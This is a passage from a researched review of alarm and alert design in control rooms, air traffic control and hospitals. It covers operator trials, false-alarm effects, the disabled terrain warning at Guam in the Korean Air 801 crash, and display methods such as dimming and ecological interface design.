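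Suppliers of control systems have also begun to offer assistants based on language models, which can summarise recent alarms, find a procedure and answer an operator's questions. They promote these as a way to save time and avoid shutdowns. Their promises, and a program's accuracy in sorting past alarm floods, are weaker evidence than a trial that gives operators the same faults with and without the assistant and compares how quickly and how well they respond. Older kinds of alarm processing have been through such trials, with mixed results.

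### Trials with operators

Fujita's trials in the late 1980s used a system that ranked alarms by colour and lowered the priority of alarms that followed from other alarms. With this system, nine crews of three experienced operators identified the first fault no faster, but they detected a second fault significantly faster in three of four scenarios. In a 1992 experiment by Fink and colleagues, operators missed half as many unusual alarms with a screen that left out the alarms that normally accompany a shutdown as with an ordinary alarm panel. One operator objected that the timing of the normal alarms helps a crew understand what is happening.

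The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which reviewed both trials, found that researchers had often changed several features of an alarm system at once, so nobody could tell which change mattered. It therefore sponsored a more careful experiment in a full control room simulator at Halden, Norway, and published the results in 2000.

Six two-person crews from a Finnish nuclear power station each completed 16 trials of 30 to 45 minutes. Each crew used all eight alarm designs twice, once in a simpler scenario, such as a turbine shutdown, and once in a more complex one, such as a small leak of reactor coolant.

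Some designs did no alarm processing. Others removed status messages, momentary alarms and alarms that didn't apply to the plant's current state, which cut the total by roughly 50 percent. A third group also removed redundant alarms, bringing the cut to roughly 75 percent. Designs that used suppression showed the less important alarms only on a separate list that operators had to call up, while those that used dynamic prioritisation moved them silently to a low-priority list that stayed in view.

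The experimenters compared the plant's condition with the best achievable result and checked each crew's actions against an expert's list. They also paused each scenario three times to ask operators what was happening and how hard they were working.

Every crew detected the faults and handled them effectively, and the alarm designs made little difference to any of these measures. The condition of the plant showed no significant effect at all. Most of the few effects elsewhere depended on how complex the scenario was. The operators nevertheless had clear preferences:

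| Question | First choices of the 12 operators |
|---|---|
| How much processing? | Most: 10; moderate: 2; none: 0 |
| Where should less important alarms go? | Separate list on request: 10; low-priority list always in view: 2 |

Operators found little useful information in the low-priority list, and worried that it might distract them or that someone might read the wrong list. But they didn't want the software to delete those alarms, because they use many of them after a reactor shutdown to confirm that equipment has responded as it should.

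The experimenters attribute the small change in performance to three things: all the alarm designs were good, the control room had plenty of other information, and the operators adapted their methods to what they had. Many ignored the message list when it filled up and looked at alarms in fixed positions instead. One operator stopped using the alarms once he recognised the fault. Alarm processing might therefore matter more in an older control room with fewer other sources of information, and the experimenters suggest repeating part of the study in one.

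Six crews are too few to show that processing has no effect. Each crew used each design only twice, in different scenarios, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. The experimenters also made many comparisons and accepted a 10 percent chance of a false positive in each, so some of the few effects they found may be due to chance.

The evidence that processing did no harm has the same weakness. Operators identified no important alarm that the software had removed, but only 72 of the 96 trials used any processing. Even if all 72 were independent, finding no such loss would be compatible with a true rate of about one loss in 25 trials. Several operators feared that the strongest processing could remove something important, and one said he preferred it only on the assumption that its logic was completely correct.

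### How many alarms can an operator handle?

The Halden experiment varied the processing and let the number of alarms follow from it. The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of operating companies and automation suppliers in Ohio, had researchers at Louisiana State University vary the rate directly. The Center wanted to know whether the benchmarks that plants generally accept are correct, according to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*

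In the first study, more than 30 trained students ran a simulated pipeline. The study measured how quickly they acknowledged each alarm, how quickly they began correcting the problem and how accurately they responded, according to Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*. Students received 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms in ten minutes. Their performance stayed about the same up to 10 alarms, but at 20 the alarms began to queue, as David Strobhar of the Center explains in Control Design's *The Keys to Operator Performance*.

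*Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (Uhack, 2010) compared two alarm lists. One showed alarms in order of arrival, with colours for priority, and the other grouped them by priority. Students acknowledged and responded to alarms significantly faster with the grouped list. The 2015 journal version, which has the same title, recommends grouping alarms by priority and limiting them to one a minute.

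That limit agrees with the standards' peak of 10 alarms in ten minutes. The students' sharp decline doesn't contradict the flat results from Halden, because the pipeline study timed people's responses to alarms, so a backlog directly worsened their results. At Halden, crews could leave alarms unread and still control the plant well using other displays. Each session in the first pipeline study also lasted only ten minutes, and the study tested no rates between 10 and 20 alarms, so the decline could begin anywhere in that range.

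A second study tested professional operators in hour-long runs at rates of 15 to 30 alarms in ten minutes. Its results are hard to compare with the students'. *How many alarms can an operator handle?* reports that even at the highest rate, the professionals faced fewer highest-priority alarms than the students had. Twenty alarms that include one emergency may be easier to manage than ten that include five, so a limit on the total is a poor guide unless the plant also keeps high-priority alarms rare.

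## How many false alarms can operators be given before they stop responding?

The limit depends partly on whether operators can check the alarms. In laboratory experiments, people who could not check alarms ignored many of them once half or more were false. People who could check an alarm in a few seconds usually did so even when nine out of ten were false, although their other work suffered. Psychologists call the loss of response after repeated false alarms the cry-wolf effect.

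### Why most alarms for rare events are false

An alarm and its operator work like two detectors in series, each with its own sensitivity and threshold. A 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods found that an operator with an alarm may do better than an operator alone only if the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low (cited in Wickens and Colcombe, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, 2007).

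The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that turn out to be real, depends on how common the event is as well as on how good the alarm is. Suppose a dangerous event occurs in 1 of every 1,000 cases. An ordinary alarm catches 95 percent of these events and also goes off in 5 percent of normal cases. A stricter alarm catches only 70 percent but goes off in just 0.1 percent of normal cases. In 100,000 cases, they would produce these results:

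| | Ordinary alarm | Strict alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Real events caught, out of 100 | 95 | 70 |
| False alarms, out of 99,900 normal cases | 4,995 | 100 |
| Total alarms | 5,090 | 170 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1.9% | 41% |

Because normal cases outnumber real events by 999 to 1, the ordinary alarm gives far more false warnings than real ones, even though its error rate on normal cases is small. If the event occurred in 1 of every 10 cases, 68 percent of the same alarm's warnings would be real.

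The strict alarm misses 30 real events, 25 of which would have set off the ordinary alarm. A designer could use both thresholds and send the less certain alerts to a lower-priority list, but that list would hold about 4,920 entries. Only 1 in 200 would be real, and operators are unlikely to find those in an emergency. They would need another way to catch the 25 events, such as a routine inspection, a second sensor that checks the list automatically, or a repeat measurement that passes the strict threshold while there is still time to act. The other 5 events set off neither alarm, so only a separate check could find them.

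Suppose the strict alarm detects 70 real events and the ordinary alarm detects 95. Operators respond to every strict alarm but only some of the ordinary ones, and can't tell which are real. They would catch more real events with the ordinary alarm only if they responded to at least 74 percent of its alarms (70 divided by 95). If they responded to half, they would catch about 48 events, compared with 70 using the strict alarm.

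### Ignoring alarms and checking them

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) tested how response rates fall as false alarms become more common. In the first experiment, 56 students did arithmetic while an alarm system inspected containers at a simulated chemical plant. The students had to decide whether to send each container back, based only on the alarm. The experimenters varied the number of faulty containers so that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of a student's alarms were real.

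Students responded to almost all alarms when 70 or 90 percent were real, but ended up responding to about 16 percent when only 10 percent were real. Individual students varied widely. Among the 35 whose alarms were real half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine-tenths of the alarms, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all.

Ignoring the alarms was often sensible, because students gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one. Anyone whose alarms were mostly false scored best by ignoring them all. In a plant or hospital, missing a real event usually does far more harm than responding to a false alarm. If the benefit of catching a real event is 99 times the harm of a needless response, then by the rule Heckerman and colleagues give, the operator should respond whenever the chance of a real event is above 1 percent. Under that rule, the operator should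 respond every time, even to the ordinary alarm in the table.

In the second experiment, 80 students could spend about eight seconds checking each container, and the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10 percent of alarms were real, most students checked nearly all of them, and they made the right decision 98 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 82 percent when 70 percent of alarms were real, because students more often trusted the alarm without checking. But checking left less time for arithmetic tasks. Students whose alarms were real half the time or less completed about 61, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

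A third experiment lengthened the check to about 14 seconds, and still only three of 60 students ignored more than 80 percent of their alarms. A fourth added another task, and the heavier workload did affect how people responded. Manzey and colleagues also cite a study from 2000 in which extra work made the cry-wolf effect much stronger. Being able to check alarms may therefore protect least against the cry-wolf effect during an alarm flood, when operators have many other things to do.

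### Acting on the alarm and trusting the silence

Joachim Meyer, a human factors researcher, distinguished between compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which means taking no action while it is silent. An operator who relies on an alarm can stop watching the gauge and do something else. Meyer argued that false alarms should reduce compliance and missed events should reduce reliance. With the ordinary alarm in the table, only 5 of the 94,910 silent cases are real events, so an operator would have good reason to trust the silence while doubting almost every alarm.

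According to Manzey and colleagues, Meyer's experiments in 2001 and 2002 supported this separation. But an experiment that Meyer and two colleagues published in 2013 found that the effects could cross over. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students trusted the absence of an alarm almost completely as long as the system rarely missed a fault, no matter how many false alarms it gave.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found a crossover in one direction only. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge. Some students had no alarm, some had a perfect one, and others had one of two faulty designs. One faulty design caught all 40 failures but added 32 false alarms, and the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

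Students whose alarm often missed failures still responded to a real alarm in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with a perfect alarm. Those who got many false alarms took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds students with no alarm took to notice a failure. They also agreed with about a third of the false alarms.

Even while the alarm was silent, the students who had been given false alarms steered worse than those who had no alarm. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they should have been able to ignore the gauge until it sounded. Dixon and colleagues suggest that the frequent interruptions may have been disruptive, or that people notice false alarms so easily that they come to distrust the whole system. Each group had only about eight students, and the gauge failed in half the trials, far more often than real equipment does.

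Wickens and Colcombe viewed false alarms more favourably. They had student pilots steer while watching for aircraft on a collision course. Lowering the alert threshold improved both accuracy and steering, although pilots complied less with the alerts. Different error rates may explain why these results differ from those of Dixon and colleagues. Lowering the threshold cut missed conflicts from 10 to 4 out of 46, while the share of alerts that were real fell only from 78 to 72 percent. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, just 56 percent of the alarms from the design prone to false alarms were real. A few extra false alarms can be worth accepting if they prevent many misses, but the gain shrinks as the threshold gets lower.

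### Air traffic controllers who act before the alert

Real operators may know their system and its surroundings well enough to compensate for false alarms. Air traffic controllers get a conflict alert when the computer predicts that two aircraft will come too close. Investigators had partly blamed the cry-wolf effect for some collisions, so Wickens, Rice and colleagues looked for it in radar recordings of 495 alerts (*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, 2009).

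Forty-five percent of the alerts were false, and the rate ranged from 28 to 58 percent across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were real or that controllers responded more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert went off. The students in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment could not have acted before an alert in this way, because they had nothing like a radar screen to show them a problem developing.

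The researchers concluded that the alerts didn't need substantial changes, except perhaps for conflicts that are hard to picture from the radar screen. Controllers relied more on the system for those conflicts but complied less with its alerts. The study compared only five facilities, and more than half of the alerts were real, so it can't show what would happen if nearly all were false.

Some alerting systems are much worse. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts and 91 percent of low-altitude warnings were nuisance alerts at American centres handling aircraft between airports. They based this on how long alerts lasted and on whether and when controllers responded. A nuisance alert can be technically correct, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 45 percent. In a West African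 system described in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts to be false, so an alert gave controllers very little reason to look up from other work.

### Alarms that state their own likelihood

Designers can also make an alarm show how likely an event is. Robert Sorkin, a psychologist who studied hearing and signal detection, observed that if one person installs an alarm, someone else will turn it off, according to Acoustics Today's *Robert Daniel Sorkin* (2019). He blamed thresholds that produce too many false alarms and proposed a likelihood alarm, which might show yellow for a possible event and red for a probable one.

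In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested likelihood alarms on people who were steering a marker while judging whether four numbers contained a signal. They concluded that the alarms could help people divide their attention and did not necessarily add to their mental load. Wickens and Colcombe point out that the likelihood alarm improved judgements of the numbers when steering was difficult, but did not improve the steering.

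Later tests were less consistent. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit when they gave student pilots three levels instead of two. In their first experiment, with 12 pilots, the extra level sped up responses when the aircraft was easy to control but slowed them when it was hard.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared a plain alarm with three-level and four-level versions, counting "no alert" as a level. The 44 students did much the same container task as in the earlier experiments and could not check the alerts. Thirty of every 100 containers were faulty, and each system gave 68 alerts. The three-level system divided them into 16 red alarms, of which 88 percent were real, and 52 yellow warnings, of which 29 percent were real. Students responded to all the red alarms but only 12 of the yellow warnings.

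A follow-up, *Do we really need more stages?*, added a plain alarm with a stricter threshold. It went off about half as often, and 69 percent of its alarms were real. The table below combines the response counts with the share of alerts that were real at each level. The last two columns are estimates, not counts from the experiments.

| System | Alerts students responded to | Faulty containers caught, out of 30 | Needless repairs |
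|---|---|---|---|
| Plain alarm | 38 of 68 | About 16 | About 22 |
| Three levels | 28 of 68 | About 18 | About 10 |
| Four levels | 29 of 68 | About 20 | About 9 |
| Stricter plain alarm | All of about 34 | About 23 | About 11 |

The extra levels mostly prevented needless repairs. Wiczorek and colleagues found no significant difference in missed faults, which matter more for safety. Students using the four-level system ignored nearly all of the lowest-level warnings, in effect using it as a stricter plain alarm. The follow-up found that students missed the fewest faults with an actual stricter alarm. That alarm detected fewer faults than the other systems, but students responded every time it sounded.

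This result may not hold where faults are rare or a single miss can kill someone. The stricter alarm missed about 7 of the 30 faulty containers, and operators using it could not have known which ones. A likelihood alarm still shows the weaker warnings, so an operator who has time can check them.

### Prescription alerts in hospitals

When a doctor prescribes a drug that could interact dangerously with another, the hospital's software may show an alert, which the doctor can usually override. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* found that doctors overrode 88.2 percent of 38,409 alerts that one large teaching hospital's software had rated "very severe". Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found an override rate of 92.2 percent among 7,098 alerts at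 a Saudi hospital.

A doctor can override an alert and still act on it, so these rates do not show how often doctors ignored alerts. At the Saudi hospital, the most common reason doctors gave for an override was that they would monitor the patient as the alert recommended, and the next was that they would adjust the dose. At the teaching hospital, pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2 percent of those cases. One combination of blood thinners caused almost half of the alerts there, so correcting one rule might remove a large share of them.

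Many overrides are also medically correct. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. If that share applied everywhere, the ideal override rate would be about 90 percent, as long as doctors acted on the right 10 percent. But the prescribing doctor had not acted in the cases that justified action. An override rate alone can't show whether doctors are using good judgement or have stopped reading the alerts.

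Ranking alerts by severity seems to help. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared records from two hospitals that used the same service to check for interactions, only one of which presented the alerts in tiers. Doctors at the hospital with tiered alerts accepted all of the most severe ones, compared with 34 percent at the other hospital, according to *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*.

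The gap is large, but the hospitals were not randomly assigned to the two systems and may have differed in other ways. Doctors at the first hospital may also have had no choice, given that the rate was exactly 100 percent. Software that refuses an order until the doctor cancels one of the drugs can produce perfect compliance even when doctors disagree with the alert.

### Alerts for patients who are getting worse

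Other hospital software looks for early signs that a patient is deteriorating or has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. These alerts have the same base-rate problem, because most patients are not about to deteriorate. *MultiCardioNet* cites a review in which staff had to examine 7.1 patients to find one who was deteriorating when they used traditional scores, and 4.9 when they used statistical models. About 14 percent of alerts from the traditional scores were therefore real, compared with 20 percent from the statistical models.

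When outside researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used product, it caught 33 percent of sepsis cases, and only 12 percent of its alerts were real, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025). Staff would have had to check about eight alerts to find one case of sepsis.

The strongest recent result comes from CONCERN, software that uses machine learning to detect when nurses are worried. Nurses tend to check on a patient more often when they notice small changes, and CONCERN turns the timing and frequency of these checks into an hourly risk score, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. Liu writes in JournalFeed that it shows the risk as green, yellow or red.

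In a trial published in 2025, researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use CONCERN or continue with usual care. Among about 60,000 admissions, 0.55 percent of patients in the CONCERN units died in hospital, compared with 0.95 percent in the usual-care units. That is one death prevented for every 250 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The trial didn't compare the three colours with a plain alarm, so it can't show how much the graded display contributed.

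A much simpler alert also significantly reduced deaths in hospital within 90 days. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports the SCREEN trial, which introduced sepsis alerts in random order on 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals and included 60,055 patients. The software used no AI and alerted the patient's nurse and doctor when the patient met at least two of three criteria. The hospitals trained staff to respond and expected them to acknowledge and document each alert.

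Other randomised trials measured how quickly patients got treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes one that combined an emergency department alert with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. In a Thai hospital, an AI alert raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1 to 68.4 percent.

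But a randomised trial of another machine-learning alert, for septic shock, found almost no effect. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026) reports that about 39 percent of patients received the recommended early treatment whether or not staff could see the alert, and that the time to antibiotics was similar. Staff may have ignored the alert, or they may already have noticed the patients it identified, as the air traffic controllers often did with conflicts.

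Non-randomised studies tend to make alerts look more effective than they are. With a sepsis system called TREWS, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't. But staff may act fastest on patients whose illness is easiest to recognise and treat, so the alert may not explain the whole difference. Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, cites a pooled analysis of 22 emergency department studies that linked sepsis alerts to a 19 percent lower risk of death. Kshatri argues that hospitals should judge alerts by their effect on care and staff workload as well as by their predictive accuracy.

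How a hospital responds to an alert may matter as much as the alert itself. The 2026 review of machine learning in nursing describes a study in which a high risk score prompted the nurse and doctor to meet about the patient. Patients just above the score that triggered a meeting were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need more intensive care or a similar escalation than patients just below it. The two groups were almost equally ill, so the difference probably came from the alert and the meeting together.

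Few studies record what staff do after an alert. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) studied the introduction of an AI warning system in Korean hospitals. Patients got critical care and stronger antibiotics somewhat sooner after an alert, but the differences could have been due to chance, and the researchers did not measure whether staff acknowledged or followed the alerts. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) have since published a plan for a randomised trial of AI warnings of cardiac arrest in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*.

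## What is lost when a system hides information?

An air traffic control centre that gets too many false alerts can switch off alerts in the areas where most of the false ones occur. The FAA did this on Guam in the 1990s, and in 1997 an airliner crashed in an area where the alerts were off.

### The low-altitude warning on Guam

Guam's air traffic control computer had a minimum safe altitude warning system. It compared each aircraft's height with the terrain and alerted a controller, visually and audibly, if the aircraft was too low or soon would be. The system originally covered everything within 55 nautical miles of the radar. It gave so many nuisance alerts that in 1993 staff prepared a version that ignored aircraft within 54 miles. This left only a ring one mile wide, about 4 percent of the original area and far from the airport, where aircraft fly lowest.

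The staff reportedly meant the change to last only until someone found a better solution, according to the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997). It took effect in February 1995. The NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) describes two missed chances to reverse it. FAA inspectors noticed in July 1995 that the warnings were off, but classed this as information that required no action. The report on their next inspection, in April 1997, didn't mention that the warnings were off.

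On August 6, 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 was approaching Guam at night in rain. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps and stay above a published minimum height at each step. The captain descended below two of these minimums, and the aircraft hit high ground about three miles from the airport. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died.

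Investigators later simulated the flight with the warning system's original settings and found that the warning would have come 64 seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that this was enough time for the approach controller to call the tower, the tower to call the crew, and the crew to avoid the hill.

But all three would have had to act promptly, and the approach controller had stopped watching the flight after handing it over to the tower. A silent low-altitude warning on a separate radar display in front of him still worked and came on about six seconds before the crash, but he apparently didn't notice it. The crew also failed to act on automatic cockpit callouts, including "minimums" 12 seconds before impact, when an immediate climb would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet. The NTSB mainly blamed how the crew flew and monitored the approach, and named the disabled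 warning as a contributing factor.

The FAA adjusted the system's settings and restored full coverage 17 days after the crash. Controllers then got about 18 nuisance alerts a day, so better settings could have removed much of the need to block the warnings. When the FAA checked the system elsewhere, it found another area, at Florence, South Carolina, where the warnings were off without anyone knowing.

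### Why an item has no fixed importance

The Guam warnings were usually a nuisance, but they could have saved lives on one occasion. Woods and colleagues object to filtering because they think the importance of any data depends on the situation (context sensitivity), as Apollo 11's 1202 alarm illustrated.

One example comes from the 1997 civil war in Zaire, where many news reports contained the same basic fact, that a town had fallen to the rebels, but its significance differed from town to town. The fall of Lubutu showed that the rebels were pursuing refugees from a rival ethnic group. At Lubumbashi, the issue was control of minerals. The fall of Kasindi meant that Ugandan forces had crossed the border, and the fall of Kisangani showed that the rebels could fight government troops effectively. A filter that ranked reports by type would have treated all four alike.

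How much an item matters also depends on the operator's reasoning. During normal operation, an alarm may be the first sign of trouble. Once the operator is looking for a cause, the same alarm may support one explanation or rule out another. If it comes after the operator has started a repair, it may mean the diagnosis was wrong. To judge the alarm's importance, a filter would need to know which stage the operator had reached.

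Two people can also read the same signs differently. *Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004) describes an experienced nurse supervising a new one in a neonatal unit. The experienced nurse walked past a baby and noticed its mottled, oddly coloured skin. She then found that a small puncture from a blood test was still bleeding and that the baby's temperature had fallen over four readings. She fetched a doctor at once, and the baby was found to have sepsis. The new nurse had also noticed the falling temperature, but had responded by turning up the incubator's heat.

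Klein and colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 such incidents, drawn from interviews with nurses, firefighters, naval officers and others. They concluded that what counts as a warning sign depends on a person's experience and on how they already understand the situation, so people do not simply collect signs until there are enough to cause concern. People may remember incidents inaccurately, and the researchers used the accounts to form hypotheses, not to test them. If they are right, a filter that showed only the temperature alarm would have hidden the mottled skin that the experienced nurse first noticed.

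So almost anything a designer removes will matter to someone in some situation. Letting operators call up hidden items helps only if they already suspect that those items are relevant. Woods and colleagues mention a nuclear accident scenario that is hard to diagnose because the critical item is usually unimportant, so an operator would have little reason to ask for it. The experiments on naive readers also showed that many people don't allow for what a display of selected information leaves out.

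### Three remedies that avoid the problem

Woods and colleagues use "finesse" for a remedy meant to get around context sensitivity without dealing with it. In 1998 they wrote that such remedies had achieved minimal success in alarm systems. In the version they published in 2002, they were slightly more positive, allowing for some local success.

One remedy for a crowded screen is to show less data. Some design guidelines have limited how much of a screen could be lit, for example to 18 percent of its pixels. But people see objects and patterns rather than pixels, so adding a few lines to group related readings can make a crowded screen easier to read. Items removed from one screen also usually end up on another, so the operator sees only a small part of the plant at a time and has to remember which screen to open next. *Alarm information in fault diagnosis* (1991) reports that engineers had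 succeeded in reducing the number of alarms, but operators had not always performed better, perhaps because seemingly redundant alarms help them follow what the plant is doing.

Another remedy is to give each item a fixed level of importance. This works best for items whose meaning hardly varies. A pilot who is about to hit the ground needs the same warning whatever else is happening, so fixed ranking suits the most urgent cockpit alerts. It works less well for a closed valve, which may be normal, a minor mistake or the reason a reactor is losing cooling water. A designer who ranks the valve by its average importance will rank it too low when the reactor is losing water.

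The third remedy is to let software decide what matters at any given moment. Software can take more of the situation into account than a fixed list can, but it may fail abruptly in circumstances its designers didn't account for. It also gives the operator another thing to monitor. In studies of automated cockpits, pilots asked one another what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. Woods and colleagues found that these questions often come up at the busiest times, when the automation is supposed to reduce the workload.

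### Making some items stand out

Woods and colleagues accept that any answer to data overload must select some data over others. They distinguish selection by enhancement, which makes chosen items easier to take in, from selection by inhibition, which blocks the rest. They prefer enhancement because operators need to stay sensitive to the other items in case they have made a mistake or the situation changes.

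People see fine detail only in the centre of the visual field, but movement at the edge can draw their eyes to something new. People who wear goggles that block the edges have trouble even moving around a room. Woods has suggested that a signal meant to redirect an operator's attention should work like peripheral vision. The operator should be able to pick it up with little effort while doing something else. It should also indicate enough about its subject for the operator to decide whether to look, unlike a single horn used for every alarm.

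Several experiments have tested whether enhancement leaves people sensitive to everything else. In 1999 Yeh, Wickens and Seagull had people search simulated terrain for military targets while wearing a see-through head-worn display. Cues on the display pointed to some of the targets, which helped people find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from an unexpected, uncued target that was more important. Later studies found that showing cues on the head-worn display worked better than showing them on a display that people had to look down at, but it made small uncued targets harder to detect. In more recent visual search experiments, people also followed cues that pointed to the wrong place.

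The important target was in plain view in these experiments. Highlighting can therefore cause some of the same losses as filtering, even though it hides nothing.

Dimming the less important items has had better results. *Heuristic automation for decluttering tactical displays* (St. John, Smallman and colleagues, 2005) tested dimming with 27 experienced U.S. Navy users in a simulated air defence task. Users watched a crowded airspace and had to respond to threatening aircraft. Software continually rated each aircraft's threat and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones.

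Users responded to threats about 25 percent sooner when the software dimmed some aircraft, and the improvement was largest for threats near the edges of the display. The software had little influence on which aircraft they judged to be threatening. They did not fully trust its ratings and spot-checked the dimmed aircraft, which they could not have done if the software had removed them. Twenty-five of the 27 users preferred the display with dimming.

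The naval result differed from the target-search results, perhaps because a dimmed aircraft was still a distinct symbol in a known place, which an experienced user could check at a glance. An uncued target hidden in terrain took effort to find, and a cue elsewhere gave people a reason to stop looking. The naval result may not hold for beginners, or for users who have stopped checking the software after months of it being almost always right.

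*Visual Search and Decluttering in Tactical Situation Displays* compared dimming with removal. Fifteen Air Force pilots searched a cluttered display and four simplified versions, in which the less relevant symbols were dimmer, dotted, smaller or absent. The pilots were faster and more accurate with all four than with the cluttered display. A designer can therefore get at least some of the benefit of a cleaner display without removing anything. The experiment measured how well pilots searched, so it doesn't show how often removal would deprive pilots of information they needed.

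### Displays that show how the parts should fit together

A designer can show how readings should relate to one another instead of guessing which ones will matter. In 1992 the engineers Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out a method for this called ecological interface design. The designer first works out the system's constraints, which are the relationships that must hold if it is working properly. Many come from physical laws, such as the conservation of mass and energy.

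Suppose a tank receives 10 litres of water a second and releases 6, so it should gain 4. If the level shows that it is gaining only 1, then 3 litres a second are unaccounted for, and either the tank is leaking or a sensor is wrong. All three readings may be within their normal limits, so no ordinary alarm would sound. A display that draws the inflow, the outflow and the change in level as connected shapes can show the mismatch as a break in the pattern. The designer doesn't have to foresee the leak, because the display relies only on the fact that water is conserved. Such a display could have given the operators at Milford Haven the overview they lacked.

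Vicente and Rasmussen describe a system at five levels, from top to bottom: its overall purpose, the balances of mass and energy, general processes such as heating or pumping, the condition of individual pieces of equipment, and the location and appearance of its parts. An operator who sees that the plant is missing its target can trace the problem down through the levels to a particular valve, or work upward from a closed valve to see what it could disrupt. Because each item appears in context, the operator has less to work out from memory.

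Most early tests used a small simulated plant that heated water in two tanks. In one study, Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente had six people run it regularly for six months. Half saw only the state of the equipment, and the other half also saw the mass and energy balances. Those with the fuller display performed more consistently, while the others occasionally took much longer than usual. People who thought about what the fuller display showed could develop a deep knowledge of the plant, but those who just reacted to its surface patterns could end up with a shallow one.

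Vicente reviewed the evidence in 2002 and concluded that ecological displays improved performance on tasks that required problem solving, but nobody had yet tested them with professional operators in a full-scale simulator. Burns and colleagues published such a test in 2008, using licensed nuclear operators. The ecological displays improved operators' awareness of the situation mainly in events that the plant's designers had not anticipated. They had no clear advantage in familiar events with written procedures. This fits the theory, since operators following a procedure already know which readings matter.

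The method is limited by the designer's knowledge of the constraints. If the designer leaves out a possible flow between two tanks, the display may indicate a leak when there is none. The balances also depend on sensors, so an operator who sees a mismatch still has to find out whether the plant or a sensor is at fault. The designer also selects information by choosing which relationships to draw.

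Many systems have no constraints as firm as the conservation of mass. Woods and colleagues rank monitored systems by how well people can model and predict them, and treat human organisations as harder to model and predict than machines. No one can write a balance equation for a civil war, for example. Hospital patients fall between machines and organisations, since doctors know a good deal about how blood pressure, heart rate and breathing are connected but can't predict every patient's response. For systems without firm constraints, a designer can still group related items and show how they differ from what is usual, but can't promise that every unforeseen problem will disturb the pattern.

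### How far the replies succeed

Operators can't ask for hidden information if they don't know it is relevant. Highlighting the important items instead of hiding the rest reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Everything stays in view, so operators may notice a relevant item without asking for it, and the naval experiment supports this. But participants in Yeh and colleagues' study missed some targets that were visible.

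Horvitz and Barry's methods can use context to compute priority. The expected value of revealed information (EVRI) can be high for a reading in one situation and zero for the same reading in another. A fixed ranking can't make that distinction, so this meets the objection to fixed importance levels. The methods still fail for any context that the model leaves out, such as a new kind of fault or a suspicion that has just occurred to the operator. Crews in the Halden experiment identified no important alarm that the software had removed, but those scenarios would not have revealed a rare loss.

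Attention is finite, so operators will leave something unread whatever the designer does. An unfiltered display also hides things by burying them, as the two-hour queue at the Three Mile Island printer showed, so showing everything isn't a safe default. But limited attention doesn't justify any particular filter. Operators who choose what to read can change their minds as they learn more, whereas an item that software has removed stays hidden until the software or a suspicious operator restores it.

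The harm from hiding information therefore depends heavily on how often situations fall outside the software's model. In an invented example, one of 100 items is critical and the operator has time to read 20. If the software shows all the items equally, the operator finds the critical one half the time. If it removes 80 items, the operator finds the critical one in 95 percent of the emergencies that the designers foresaw but in only 10 percent of the others. If it dims those 80 items instead, the operator finds the critical one in 90 percent of the foreseen emergencies and 40 percent of the others.

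| Share of emergencies that nobody foresaw | Everything shown equally | 80 items removed | 80 items dimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 86.5% | 85% |
| 20% | 50% | 78% | 80% |
| 60% | 50% | 44% | 60% |

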